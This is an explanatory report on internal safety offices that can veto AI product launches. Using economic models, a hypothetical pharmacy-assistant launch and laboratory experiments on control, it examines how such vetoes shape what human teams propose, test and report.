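# Internal safety teams that can block deployment, and how they change what is built, tested and reported

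## What it means for an internal team to hold a veto

Many organisations employ people to check other people's projects, and some let them stop those projects. A credit officer at a bank can refuse a loan that a branch wants to make. From 1954 to 1974 the CIA had a Counterintelligence Staff that vetted sources other officers had recruited. Several frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, now have safety bodies with some say over whether to release a model. The strongest form of this power is a veto, which lets an office stop a project that the team running it wants to continue. In this report, the reviewer is the office or person that vets a project, and the overseen team is the team running it.

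A veto affects the projects that the reviewer stops. It may matter more for the projects it never stops, because a development team that expects a refusal can change what it proposes, what it tests and what it tells the reviewer. How much the team changes depends on what the veto consists of, and people use the word for very different arrangements.

### One launch under four arrangements

A hypothetical company has built a telephone assistant to answer pharmacists' questions about drug interactions. The product team wants to launch on 1 March. In late February, the company's four-person safety office reviews the test results and finds that the assistant gave dangerous answers to 3 of 400 questions. The office wants to delay the launch. The product team thinks this error rate is probably lower than that of a tired pharmacist using a reference book.

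Under an advisory review, the office makes a recommendation that someone else, here the head of product, may reject, so the office has to persuade that person. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) lists some ways to put pressure on a company that can lawfully ignore its reviewers: the reviewers can publish their view or threaten to resign, and other employees can threaten to leave. These are drastic steps, and it is hard to imagine anyone taking them over three answers in 400.

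A temporary hold lets the office stop the launch for a limited time, say ten working days. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a set of recommendations for a single US project to build artificial general intelligence, includes a version of this. Any staff member worried about an imminent and extreme risk could trigger a first halt, and longer pauses would need increasingly senior approval.

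The burden of proof determines what happens when the ten days run out. Either the team must show that the system is safe, or the reviewer must show that it is dangerous. If the hold lapses by default, the safety office has ten days to prove that the assistant is dangerous. If the hold lasts until the product team has made its case, the team will miss the 1 March date. The AGI proposal puts the burden on the technical team, which would have to present a safety case to a board before it resumed training the system. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

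An office with a veto can block a launch indefinitely, but the product team keeps its budget and engineers, and it can repair the assistant and come back in April. If the office instead uses a power to end the project, the company closes the project and the engineers move to other work. Disclosing the three bad answers therefore means perhaps a month of repairs for the product team under a veto, but it may mean losing the product if the office can end the project.

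Senior leaders can override most vetoes, which means deciding to proceed against the reviewer's judgement. If the chief executive can override the safety office with a telephone call, its veto is close to an advisory review.

### Formal authority, real authority and two kinds of mistake

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority from real authority. Formal authority is the right to decide under the rules, while real authority is effective control over the decision, whoever holds that right. The paper attributes the gap between them to information. A superior who knows little about a project will usually approve what a better-informed subordinate recommends, for fear of choosing something worse.

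A safety office that reads only the product team's two-page summary may likewise hold a complete veto on paper while the product team makes the decision in practice. Conversely, an advisory office has a good deal of real authority, though no formal authority, if the chief executive has never rejected its recommendations.

Reviewers also make mistakes. They can stop a project that should have gone ahead (a false block) or let through one that should have stopped (a false pass). *Human fallibility and economic organization* (1985), by the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, gives a simple formula for the tradeoff between these errors. If two people each independently approve a project with probability *p*, and the project needs both approvals, it survives with probability *p*².

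In an invented example, a manager deciding alone approves 90 of every 100 good projects and 30 of every 100 bad ones. Suppose a second reviewer, equally good at judging projects, must also approve each one and decides independently. Good projects now pass with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and bad ones with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. False passes fall from 30 to 9 per 100 bad projects, while false blocks rise from 10 to 19 per 100 good ones. In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz point out that the same is true of committees, where requiring more votes for approval reduces false passes but increases false blocks. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many projects are bad and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

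### The same veto in different hands

Even if the pharmacy company's safety office has a proper veto, the strength of that veto depends largely on whom the reviewer reports to. If the head of the office answers to the head of product, every refusal puts her in conflict with the person who appraises her work. Reporting to the board of directors reduces that problem but does not remove it. As Schuett and colleagues observe, senior management or the board can disband an internal body at will, and its members have little protection when they argue for unwelcome measures. An external body working under a contract is more independent, but it takes longer to find out what is going on inside the company.

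The rule for overriding a veto matters about as much. A company might let one executive overrule the safety team in private, or require a board vote with written reasons. Schuett and colleagues give the example of a contract that lets directors override an ethics board only if they reach the same voting majority as that board. Published rules are often vaguer. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies and found it unclear who made the final decision or held a veto.

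A veto is also harder to use the later the review comes. At the design stage the assistant is only a plan, and an instruction to keep it away from questions about children's doses takes an afternoon to carry out. After training, the stage at which a model learns from data, the same instruction may take weeks of computing. By release the company has announced a date and signed customers, so an executive who wants to override the office can cite plenty of reasons. Aghion and Tirole mention outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only once it is submitted. But reviewers can't count an assistant's dangerous answers while it is still a plan.

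Public release may be too late for the first review of an AI model, since a company's own staff can use it before customers do. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on how companies should govern such internal use, proposes that one team test the model before staff use it and that a separate, more independent board use the team's report to decide whether to allow that use.

That proposal also bears on who runs the tests. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, notes that the people who develop an AI model often also evaluate it. They have strong incentives to ship quickly and may play down a worrying result, consciously or not. Handing testing to the reviewer could help, but Schuett and colleagues warn that teams that rely on an ethics board's risk assessments may assess risks less thoroughly themselves.

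### The three lines model

Companies in many industries divide this work according to *The IIA's Three Lines Model* (2020, updated 2024), a standard scheme from the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional association. Operating teams, the first line, make the product and manage its risks. Risk and compliance functions, the second line, help, monitor and challenge the operating teams. Internal audit, the third line, examines whether the company governs itself and manages its risks properly, and reports to the board. All three roles operate at the same time, so a project does not pass through them in sequence.

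Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, traces the scheme to the late 1990s or early 2000s and its popularity to the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals that Schuett cites, 75 per cent said their organisation followed it. But Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the scheme as a whole helps organisations reduce risk, only studies of internal audit on its own.

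A safety office with a veto belongs with the risk and compliance functions. When it refuses the pharmacy launch, it makes a management decision. The IIA considers such functions never fully independent of management, whoever they report to. It normally has internal auditors stay out of management's decisions. If auditors had helped decide on the launch and the board later asked them whether the launch process was sound, they would be assessing their own work. For the same reason, the IIA has auditors decline to vouch for any activity they run or recently ran. If a chief auditor has taken on such a job, a qualified outsider has to check that work.

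Auditors can, however, examine how the veto works. Schuett describes a division of labour in which the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risk is, and the chief auditor tells the board how far to trust that report. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, list release gates, escalation and override controls among the things an auditor could examine. At the pharmacy company, the auditors might ask whether the safety office saw all 400 answers or a summary of them, and whether anyone overruled the office without leaving a record. These questions relate to a common criticism that Schuett reports, that risk functions may not realise they see only what the operating teams choose to show them.

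### What can change in the overseen team

A year later, when everyone knows how the safety office behaves, the veto may have changed which projects the product team proposes. Perhaps the engineers thought of a version that patients could ring themselves, but dropped it because they expected a refusal. The calculation above with 90 and 30 per cent leaves this out because it assumes a fixed supply of good and bad projects. Sah and Stiglitz (1984), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, noted that the way an organisation approves projects also affects which projects it has to choose from.

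The team may also change what it tests. It may run more tests because it needs evidence to get the office's approval, or fewer because it wants to avoid a bad result. It may also change what it reports, putting the three dangerous answers on the first page, putting them in an appendix or leaving them out. Aghion and Tirole predict that when a superior holds the formal right to decide, subordinates may pass on less information if the two sides want different things, and more if their aims are close. The fourth effect is on relations between the teams. Engineers may treat the safety office as an opponent and send a lawyer to the meetings, or they may call it in the first week to ask for advice.

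A veto can lead teams to censor themselves, meaning they don't propose, test or report something because they expect a refusal. This does harm when it hides a danger or stops a good idea, but the company is better off when a team quietly abandons a reckless project for the same reason.

### Why the number of vetoes misleads

Suppose the pharmacy company's safety office reviewed forty launches last year and blocked one. That record is consistent with the office being a formality, but also with the company having excellent engineers.

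An office that rarely blocks a launch may be weak. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that shift real authority to subordinates, and four people reviewing forty launches, each with a deadline, have both problems. Or the projects may be good, perhaps because teams have learned what the office looks for and build it in from the start, in which case the veto influences their work without being used. Teams may also censor themselves, so that risky proposals and awkward results never reach the office. Or the reviewer may ask informally for a change, which the team makes before the office formally approves the launch. A high number of vetoes is no easier to interpret, since it may come from a vigilant reviewer, a timid one or a run of careless teams.

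Other records could separate these explanations.

| Reason for few vetoes | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Weak reviewer | Faults planted on purpose get through; reviewers spend little time on each case and see only summaries; approved launches later cause harm |
| Good projects | Outside experts who re-examine a random sample of approved launches, without knowing the verdict, find few faults |
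| Self-censorship | Planning notes hold ideas that never reached review; proposals fall when the veto begins, but not in similar teams without one; staff admit in anonymous surveys to skipping tests or leaving out results |
| Quiet settlement | Successive drafts change after informal talks with the reviewer; teams withdraw proposals and return with safer ones |

Planted faults are probably the cleanest of these tests because the company knows the right answer in advance, but they measure only whether the reviewer catches faults in the work it receives. False blocks are harder to detect, since nobody sees what a blocked launch would have done. Overrides help a little, because when leaders launch anyway, the outcome may show whether the reviewer was right. However, leaders presumably overrule the reviewer mostly when they already believe the launch is safe. Ideas that a team dropped before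 review are the hardest to recover, because few companies have any reason to record them.

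## What economic models predict about teams and reviewers

Economists have mostly studied dropped ideas and skipped tests by modeling what a self-interested team would do. They assign each side a payoff, assume each can foresee the other's moves, and derive the conditions under which the team searches, tests or tells the truth. Such models can show how a veto leads to self-censorship even when everyone acts rationally, but not how often this happens in real companies. Their results may also depend on small assumptions, such as whether the reviewer can see how many tests the team ran.

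### Searching for ideas that someone may overrule

Aghion and Tirole ask how hard a subordinate will look for a good project when his superior may overrule him. Several projects look alike at first. Through effort, the subordinate has a probability *e* of learning what all of them are worth, and the superior has a probability *E* of learning the same. The superior has the formal right to decide, so she picks her own favourite if she is informed and otherwise approves what an informed subordinate recommends.

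Let *b* be the value to the subordinate of getting his favourite option. His effort benefits him only when the superior doesn't know enough to choose for herself, so he searches until the marginal cost of effort equals (1 − *E*)*b*, where *E* is the probability that she is informed. Suppose *b* is 10. If she is informed 20 per cent of the time, raising his chance of success by ten percentage points is worth 0.1 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.8 to him. If she is informed 70 per cent of the time, it is worth 0.3. She investigates more when the stakes are high, when their aims differ and when he does less, which discourages him further. Giving him the formal right to decide raises his effort, but she loses control over the choice. Laboratory experiments on control test whether people put in less effort in this way.

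Unlike this superior, a safety office can refuse a project but can't replace it with one of its own, so the product team only has to consider how likely a refusal is. If the office refuses only dangerous versions, the team keeps most of the reward for finding a safe one.

Aghion and Tirole also distinguish their case from ordinary monitoring. When both sides know in advance what counts as misconduct, as with embezzlement or tax evasion, closer checks make people behave better. Closer checks discourage a subordinate who still has to discover what a good project looks like. Checking whether engineers ran a required test is ordinary monitoring, while judging an unfamiliar product is closer to Aghion and Tirole's case.

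A veto can even raise a team's effort to find a safer design. Suppose the pharmacy company's product team could launch an assistant today that answers any question, which is worth 7 to the team, while a safer design worth 10 would take months to find. If the team is free to choose, a successful search gains it only 3. If the safety office will refuse the unrestricted version, a successful search gains it 10. When a referee asked Aghion and Tirole about a project that the subordinate already knows is good for him and bad for the organisation, they answered that the best contract rules such a project out, or gives the superior a conditional veto if its value only becomes clear later.

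The model also predicts when a subordinate will share information that would make the superior's own investigation easier. He passes it on if the share of *b* that he would still get from her favourite project is larger than *e*, his own chance of being informed. For example, if the office's preferred version would give the product team 60 per cent of what it wants, and the team has an 80 per cent chance of finding its own favourite, the team withholds the information. In the basic model, a team with the formal right to decide always shares at least as much as a subordinate one. A subordinate team can be more open only when sharing is a burden to it and the two sides' aims are close.

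These results describe a single encounter. A superior who deals with many subordinates over the years can build a reputation for overruling only the projects that would lose money. In a single encounter, subordinates would have no reason to believe a promise to do this, because she would overrule whenever it suited her. Subordinates also believe she won't interfere if she is overloaded with work. Aghion and Tirole note that a promise to spend the time playing golf would not convince them, because nothing would hold her to it.

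### When it pays not to look

A team that already has a project must decide whether to look for faults in it. Suppose the pharmacy assistant has a serious fault with probability 0.2. A test costs the product team 1 and always finds the fault, which the team can then fix privately for 10. An undiscovered fault later costs the team 30 in complaints and lost bonuses. The launch is worth 100 to the team.

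Without a veto, testing costs 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 on average and skipping the test costs 0.2 × 30 = 6, so the team tests.

Now suppose the team must report every fault it finds, and the safety office permanently blocks the launch in half of those cases. When it finds a fault, the team loses 100 half the time and pays 10 for the fix the other half. Testing now costs 1 + 0.2 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10) = 12, and skipping still costs 6, so the team stops testing. If the office blocks a reported fault with probability *r*, testing costs 3 + 18*r*, which reaches 6 when *r* is one in six. An office that blocked one reported fault in five would therefore receive no reports, and its files would show launches with no faults or vetoes even though faults were reaching pharmacists.

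The office can get the team to test again by refusing every untested launch, which puts the burden of proof on the team. The team then loses all 100 if it skips the test, compared with 12 if it tests, or 21 if it tests and the office blocks every fault.

Much depends on whether the team has to report the faults it finds. A team that can quietly fix a fault loses 3 whatever the office would have done, so it tests and launches a sound product, though the office never hears of the problem. The outcome is worse if the team can hide a fault but can't fix it without the office noticing. If the office blocks a share *r* of reported faults, the team loses 30 by hiding a fault and 10 + 90*r* by reporting it, so it hides faults once *r* exceeds 2/9. Refusing untested launches doesn't solve this, because the team can run the test, hide any fault and lose only 7 on average. To prevent it, someone outside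 the team has to see the test results.

The example also assumes that only the team can test. If the office tests every launch itself and blocks half of the faulty ones, the team gains nothing by not testing. It loses 0.2 × 55 = 11 if it skips its own test, compared with 3 if it finds and fixes the fault before the office's test.

A milder block has a similar effect. If a block causes a delay that costs the team 10, and the fault is then fixed, testing costs at most 5 and the team keeps testing. Making the team bear more of the harm also encourages testing. If an undiscovered fault cost the team 70, it would test unless the office blocked more than 61 per cent of reported faults.

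The office and the team in this example meet only once, so the office has no reason to keep a promise to be lenient after it hears of a fault. If they met every month, the office would have good reason to keep its promises, because the team would stop reporting faults if the office became known for blocking more than one reported fault in six.

### Paying people for bad news

Companies can also try to reward people for warnings. In *Is no news bad news?*, Levitt and Snyder (1997) study a manager who wants a project leader to work hard and to warn her early if the project is likely to fail. The leader chooses high or low effort, which she can't observe. He then privately learns the probability *x* that the project will succeed and reports a figure to her, after which she may cancel the project. If it continues, success earns the company *G* and failure loses it *B*, so continuing is profitable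 on average when *x* is above *B*/(*B* + *G*). Neither minds risk, and she can't pay him less than a minimum wage.

A manager can get a project leader to report bad news without paying extra if she uses it only to prepare, for example by licensing another company's technology as a fallback. The project still runs to the end, so she can pay the leader by results. If she instead cancels the project, nobody learns whether it would have succeeded, and she loses her best evidence of how hard the leader worked. Levitt and Snyder think the same logic applies to milder interventions, such as adding resources to a project.

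Under the best contract in their model, the leader earns the most if the project succeeds, less if it is cancelled because of his warning, and the least if it fails without one. If the manager cancels whenever the chance of success, *x*, is below a cutoff *z*, the bonus for a warning has to be *z* times the bonus for success. With a cutoff of 50 per cent and a success bonus of 8, a leader who gives his project a 30 per cent chance expects a bonus of 2.4 if he stays silent and gets 4 if he warns the manager.

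A bonus for bad news weakens the incentive to work hard, so the success bonus has to be larger. The success bonus equals the extra cost of high effort divided by E_H[max(*x*, *z*)] − E_L[max(*x*, *z*)], which is how much high effort raises the average *x* when every value below the cutoff *z* is counted as *z*.

This example uses invented numbers in these formulas. Success earns 100 and failure loses 100, so the company breaks even at a 50 per cent chance of success. High effort costs the leader 1 more than low effort, and the minimum wage is zero. After low effort, every value of *x* between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so the probability that *x* falls below any value *t* in that range is *t*. After high effort, that probability is *t*³, which raises the average value of *x* from 0.5 to 0.75.

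| Manager's policy | Bonus for success | Bonus for a warning that ends the project | Average pay | Company's profit after pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never cancel | 4.0 | none | 3.0 | 47.0 |
| Cancel below 50 per cent | 7.1 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 47.7 |
| Cancel below 41 per cent | 5.8 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 48.3 |

The company does best if it lets projects with a 41 to 50 per cent chance of success continue, even though it expects to lose money on each, because it saves more in pay than these projects lose. Levitt and Snyder prove that a manager who wants high effort should always set the cutoff below the break-even point. The size of the gap depends on the stakes. With gains and losses of 300 in the same illustration, the best cutoff rises to about 47 per cent, so this argument for tolerance is weak where failure would cause very large losses.

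The manager may find this promise hard to keep. When she hears that the chance of success is 45 per cent, she expects to lose 10 by continuing and will want to cancel. If the leader foresees this, he will believe only a cutoff of 50 per cent, and the company may then do better without warnings. With gains and losses of 30, it earns 12 if it never asks for warnings and 10.5 if it does. The company could avoid this problem by letting the leader decide whether to cancel. Given the bonuses in the bottom row of the table, he would choose a cutoff of 41 per cent himself.

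These results depend on pay being tied to outcomes. A leader on a fixed salary loses no pay by being honest, but he has no financial reason to work hard either. For many engineers, promotion probably serves as the bonus, so it matters whether a cancelled project counts against them. Levitt and Snyder had no systematic data to test the model and offer anecdotes instead, such as honour codes that punish people less if they come forward. They also point out that independent auditors can report bad news freely because they didn't cause it, unless they have a mistake of their own to hide.

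In Sun's (2024) model, an evaluator decides whether and when to fire an agent. The agent can conceal bad news only at some loss to itself, and does so if the benefit is large enough. A company that can't reward warnings might therefore make concealment harder, for instance by automatically recording every test.

### What reaches the reviewer

A reviewer's strictness also affects which projects are submitted. Carpenter and Ting (2007), in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, model a company seeking a regulator's approval for a product, though a product team facing a safety office has similar choices. The company has a private estimate, high or low, of the product's quality. At each stage it may test the product, apply for approval or withdraw. It can run up to two tests, and the regulator also sees the results. Tests and applications both cost money. If the regulator approves a product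 of quality *x*, the company gains *x* and the regulator gains *x* − *k*, so the regulator wants to approve only products with expected quality above its standard *k*. Carpenter and Ting set *k* so that a product needs one successful test to meet the standard if the company's estimate is high, and two if it is low.

In an invented example, 30 per cent of companies privately estimate their product's quality at 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the rest estimate theirs at 0.30. The regulator's standard for approval is 0.41. One successful test raises the two estimates to 0.45 and 0.36. The regulator sees the successful test but not the private estimate. If every company with one success applied, the average quality would be just under 0.40, too low to approve. But rejecting them all would also block the products estimated at 0.45, which meet the standard.

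In one equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour that neither side gains by leaving, the regulator rejects just enough applications that companies with low estimates do equally well by applying now or testing again. After one success, all companies with high estimates and about 55 per cent of those with low ones apply, and average quality is exactly 0.41. If a test costs 0.005 and an application 0.2, the regulator rejects 25 per cent of these applications. About 37 per cent of all these applications end in a false pass and 13 per cent in a false block.

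If the regulator raises its standard slightly, to 0.415, only 44 per cent of the companies with low estimates apply after one success. False passes fall to 33 per cent of applications and false blocks rise to 14 per cent. The rejection rate stays at 25 per cent, so counting vetoes would not reveal the change.

In the model, making applications more expensive can make the regulator more trusting. If an application costs 0.3 instead of 0.2, companies with low estimates have more reason to test again before applying. The regulator can then keep them indifferent with fewer rejections, about 7 per cent, and false passes rise to 45 per cent of applications. It would be rash to infer from this that long approval forms make safety offices lax.

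These errors arise because the company knows things the regulator doesn't. Carpenter and Ting note that a regulator who had the same knowledge and could run the tests itself would make neither error. They assume that the company can't hide a failed test and that it can run at most two tests. If more tests were allowed, a company might abandon a product after an early failure even though the product would have turned out well.

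Carpenter and Ting also examined the US Food and Drug Administration's approvals of new medicines and found support for one of the model's stranger predictions, that under particular conditions larger companies' products are less likely to be false passes. That evidence concerns an outside regulator, so bank data on loans that need a second approval are a closer test of what happens inside an organisation.

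### Reviewers with too much or too little to lose

The reviewer's standard, taken as given so far, probably depends in practice on what the reviewer personally stands to lose. Suppose a launch is worth 100 to the pharmacy company and a harmful failure would cost it 1,000. The company should block the launch if the probability of harm is above 10 per cent, because the expected loss is then more than 100.

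The head of the safety office may weigh the risks differently from the company. Suppose she would bear 100 of the harm, through blame and damage to her career, but only 1 of the loss from a cancelled launch. She blocks when the probability of harm times 100 is more than 1, so her threshold is 1 per cent. She would therefore stop a launch with a 5 per cent risk, even if it would earn the company 100 against an expected loss of 50 from harm. This kind of imbalance seems likely wherever people can see the harm from a false pass but not the benefits lost to a false block.

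If the reviewer shares in the profits instead, she might bear 10 of the harm and 10 of the lost launch. She would then gain from blocking only if the risk exceeded 100 per cent, so she never blocks. To block at the same risk level as the company, she would have to bear the same fraction of each loss, for example 2 of the lost launch and 20 of the harm.

On the company's figures, the reviewer with a 1 per cent threshold is far too cautious, but those figures may leave out harm to patients. If that brings the total harm to 10,000, the right threshold for society is 100 divided by 10,000, or 1 per cent, the same as hers, although she chose it to protect herself. But if patients also benefit from the assistant, so that the launch is worth 500 in all, society's threshold is 5 per cent. She is then too cautious, and the company, at 10 per cent, is too lax.

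If a reviewer escapes blame whenever senior leaders overrule her, she has a reason to object to almost everything and leave the decision to them. The company can discourage this by also recording the cases where she objected and the launch went well.

### Who pays for the evidence, and when the search stops

The thresholds above apply to a finished project with a known risk. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a project whose risk is still uncertain, where the team pays for research that gradually reveals it. Everyone sees the results and updates a shared belief *q*, the probability that the project is good. The team gains from approval whether the project is good or bad. The reviewer gains *v*_G from approving a good project and gets a negative payoff, *v*_B, from approving a bad one. She breaks even when *q* × *v*_G + (1 − *q*) × *v*_B = 0. For a reviewer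 who shares the pharmacy company's interests, a good launch is worth 100 and a harmful one 100 − 1,000 = −900, so she breaks even when *q* is 90 per cent, which is the same as the 10 per cent risk threshold above.

The team's best plan is to continue research until the belief either rises to the reviewer's approval standard or falls so low that more research isn't worth the cost. A higher standard makes the team give up sooner, because the team has to do more work for the same reward.

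Suppose 60 of 100 projects are good, the team values each launch at 100, and nobody loses anything from delay. Research is expensive enough that a team required to show a 90 per cent chance that a project is good gives up when the estimated chance falls to 11 per cent.

| Approval standard | Team gives up at | Good projects launched, of 60 | Bad projects launched, of 40 | Company's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
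| 90 per cent | 11 per cent | 56 | 6.2 | 0 |
| 99 per cent | 17 per cent | 52 | 0.5 | 4,730 |
| 99.9 per cent | 25 per cent | 47 | 0.05 | 4,630 |

With the standard at 90 per cent, the company gains nothing from 62 launches, because the team stops its research as soon as the reviewer would approve, when the expected harm still cancels the expected benefit. With a 99 per cent standard, the company loses four good launches but avoids nearly all the bad ones. Raising the standard to 99.9 per cent makes so many teams give up that the company's gain falls slightly. So even a company that cares only about its own losses can benefit from a reviewer who is stricter than its own 10 per cent risk threshold, if the team can respond with more evidence.

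Henry and Ottaviani compare three ways of organising the approval. In the first, the team may apply only once and the reviewer must accept or reject, so the team stops its research at her break-even belief, as in the top row of the table. In the second, the reviewer can always ask for more research, and she does because she doesn't pay for it. The team therefore gives up earlier. If she lost nothing by waiting, she would never be satisfied, and the team would have no reason to start. In the third, she commits in advance to a standard. She sets it above her break-even belief but below the standard she would apply if she could keep asking, and both sides are better off than in the second.

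The reviewer needs some discipline to keep to the announced standard. If the standard is 99 per cent and a project reaches 95 per cent, the company would gain by launching it immediately. But a team that expects the reviewer to give in will stop at 95 per cent. In Levitt and Snyder's model, the manager has the opposite temptation, to cancel projects that she promised to let run.

Which arrangement is best for the two sides combined depends on the cost of research. If tests are free and delay is harmless, an announced standard prevents both the approval of bad projects and the rejection of good ones, whereas a single application lets through too many bad projects. Henry and Ottaviani find that a single application is better when research is expensive enough. The reviewer ignores both the team's research costs and its benefit from a launch, so any standard she sets is too strict for the two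 sides combined.

That conclusion is based only on the payoffs of the team and the reviewer, so it includes harm to patients only if the reviewer takes that harm into account. A company whose products endanger outsiders therefore can't use this result to justify a weak safety office unless its reviewer already gives full weight to harm to those outsiders.

Henry and Ottaviani also assume that everyone sees the research results. They note that little changes if the team sees the results first, as long as it can prove what it found and the reviewer knows how long the research lasted. If the reviewer doesn't know that, the team can choose which results to show her. Suppose a dangerous assistant passes a safety test 10 per cent of the time by luck. A team that runs the test ten times in private has a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one pass to show the reviewer. If she thinks the team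 ran the test once, she will take that pass as good evidence that the assistant is safe.

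## Laboratory experiments on being controlled or overruled

The teams in these economic models respond only to what they stand to gain or lose. Real engineers may also feel insulted by a veto, or become discouraged when someone else makes the final decision. Economists have tested such reactions by having volunteers, mostly students, play games for money in which one player can restrict or overrule another. Psychologists have studied how people's judgement changes when they expect to have to explain themselves to someone.

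### What happens when a principal imposes a minimum

*The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) describes a game between two players, an agent who starts with 120 points and a principal who starts with none. The agent chooses how many points to give up, and the principal receives double that number. A purely selfish agent gives nothing. Before the agent chooses, the principal may impose a minimum gift at no cost to herself. The minimum was 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the game, and about 70 pairs of students in Zurich played each version. Every agent stated in advance how much he would give with the minimum and without it, so the experiment compares two choices by the same people.

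| Available minimum | Average gift if the principal leaves the agent free | Average gift if she imposes the minimum | Principal's average income, free and controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 25.1 | 12.2 | 50.2 and 24.4 |
| 10 points | 23.0 | 17.5 | 46.0 and 35.0 |
| 20 points | 17.4 | 25.4 | 34.8 and 50.8 |

A minimum of 5 points rules out only the smallest gifts, but imposing it halved the average gift. Most agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum. Many principals seem to have expected this, since about seven in ten chose not to impose the minimum when it was 5 or 10 points.

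Most of the agents who gave less told Falk and Kosfeld that they took the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom to choose. People's explanations of their own behaviour aren't always reliable, but another version of the game supports this one. When the experimenters imposed the minimum of 10 themselves, agents gave more than when a principal had chosen the same minimum. So the agents were probably reacting to the principal's decision to control them, rather than taking the minimum as a suggestion that 10 was an acceptable gift.

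Control can still raise the average gift, because a minimum makes people who would have given almost nothing give more. In an invented example, four of ten agents would give nothing without control and six would give 40, for an average of 24. The principal imposes a minimum of 10, and three of the six generous agents resent it and drop to 10. The four selfish agents now give 10 each, but the average falls to 19. If the minimum is 20 and the same three agents drop to it, the average rises to 26. In this group, control raises the average once the minimum is above about 17.

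The principal in this game cares about the average gift, but a safety office may care much more about the worst launch. A rule that gets the most careless teams to do more could then be worth having, even if it leads conscientious teams to do somewhat less.

### Replications and a field test

Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the versions with minimums of 5 and 10 four times, with 476 participants in all. Agents again resented control, but less strongly, and the lost generosity was usually too small to make setting a minimum significantly worse for the principal than leaving the agent free. FORRT's entry on *The Hidden Costs of Control*, in an online atlas of replications, lists this as the only replication, with a mixed outcome, but it leaves out other experiments that reproduced the drop in gifts while testing variations of the game. Schmelz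 and Ziegelmeyer (2020), who compare people from the former East and West Germany, also describe the laboratory evidence from several countries as mixed on whether the effect is large enough to matter. Some people do seem to respond badly to control, but the halving of gifts in the first study is probably a poor guide to how much a company would lose.

A field experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short jobs for pay, was closer to ordinary work. The 693 workers didn't know they were in an experiment. They looked at photographs of lacrosse matches and typed in five pieces of information from each, or declared the photograph unreadable. Everyone received a dollar for the first 20 photographs, whatever the quality of their work. For the next 20, a randomly chosen group learned that anyone who declared more than 8 unreadable would lose the dollar. Only 2 of the 20 were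 unreadable, so an honest worker would have stayed well under the limit.

The limit reduced workers' correct work by 5.5 per cent. The fall was 8.7 per cent among the more motivated half, who had spent more time on the job when nobody was checking, while the less motivated half's output didn't change. Correct work fell by about 20 per cent on the hardest third of the photographs but didn't change significantly on the easiest third. The limit reduced the number of both very poor and very good performers.

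The experimenters deliberately chose a check that was easy to evade. A lazy worker could call every photograph readable and type in nonsense. The result is therefore weak evidence about checks that catch bad work. It is more worrying for a safety office that mainly collects forms. If the pharmacy company's engineers respond like these workers, a checklist that anyone can fill in without thinking will not improve the careless engineers' work, and the careful ones will put less work into the difficult questions about drug interactions.

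### Rules that apply to everyone

Control can have hidden costs even when both sides have the same financial interests, as a product team and a safety office might if their bonuses both depended on the company's profits. *Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives* reports this result from a game in which a principal could limit how far an agent returned a favour to an investor, and the principal and agent gained from the same outcomes. The costs were smaller when the restriction came from an impersonal rule.

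That fits the milder reaction to a minimum set by the experimenters. Similarly, an experiment on automated supervision found that control by software did not harm people's performance, but only control by a human improved it. In another variant of the minimum-gift game, the hidden cost disappeared when the minimum applied to both players.

A company could apply these findings with fairly little effort. It could require a review of every launch above a certain size, so that no team has reason to think the safety office has singled it out. It could also set rules for the office, such as a requirement to reply within ten working days. We can only guess whether this would work on engineers who know the reviewer personally, but the main drawback of trying it is that the office would also have to review some harmless launches.

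### Keeping the last word

A minimum still lets the agent choose anything above it. In *The Lure of Authority* (2013), Fehr, Herz and Wilkening studied what happens when one player can overrule another altogether. They turned Aghion and Tirole's model of a superior and a subordinate into a card game and ran it, with some variations, with 504 people, mainly students in Zurich.

The two players, a principal and an agent, see 36 cards. One is face up and pays each of them 10 points. Of the 35 face-down cards, one is the principal's favourite and pays her 40, another is the agent's favourite and pays him 40, and the other 33 pay nothing. Each player's favourite also pays the other player either 20 or 35, depending on the version. The principal starts with the authority to pick a card and may hand it to the agent before the search begins. Each player then chooses a search level *s* from 0 to 100,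 which is the percentage chance of finding out what every card is worth. Searching costs 25 × (*s*/100)² points. The player without authority then recommends a card, and the player with authority picks one.

Theory predicts that the principal should keep authority when the agent's favourite pays her 20, and hand it over when it pays her 35, because the agent searches harder once he has it and she loses little if he gets his way. When the agent's favourite paid 35, principals handed over authority only about 40 per cent of the time. Their own estimates of how hard the agents would search implied that delegating was usually profitable, so undue pessimism about the agents does not explain the low rate. Fehr and colleagues report that the actual gain from delegating was large, although the predicted gain was as small as 0.7 points in one version, which might explain some indifference.

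Principals apparently disliked being overruled. Some delegated, learned what the cards were worth, and then saw the agent choose his own favourite anyway. These principals were less likely to delegate in the next round than principals who had learned nothing and received the same payment from the agent's favourite. Delegation was also more common in a version where the principal never learned the cards' values and so could not be overruled.

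These principals resemble a chief executive deciding whether to give a safety office a binding veto. If executives share the students' reluctance, some will keep the right to override the office even when giving it up would benefit the company. The same reluctance may lead a safety office to keep a veto over routine launches that product teams could safely decide on themselves.

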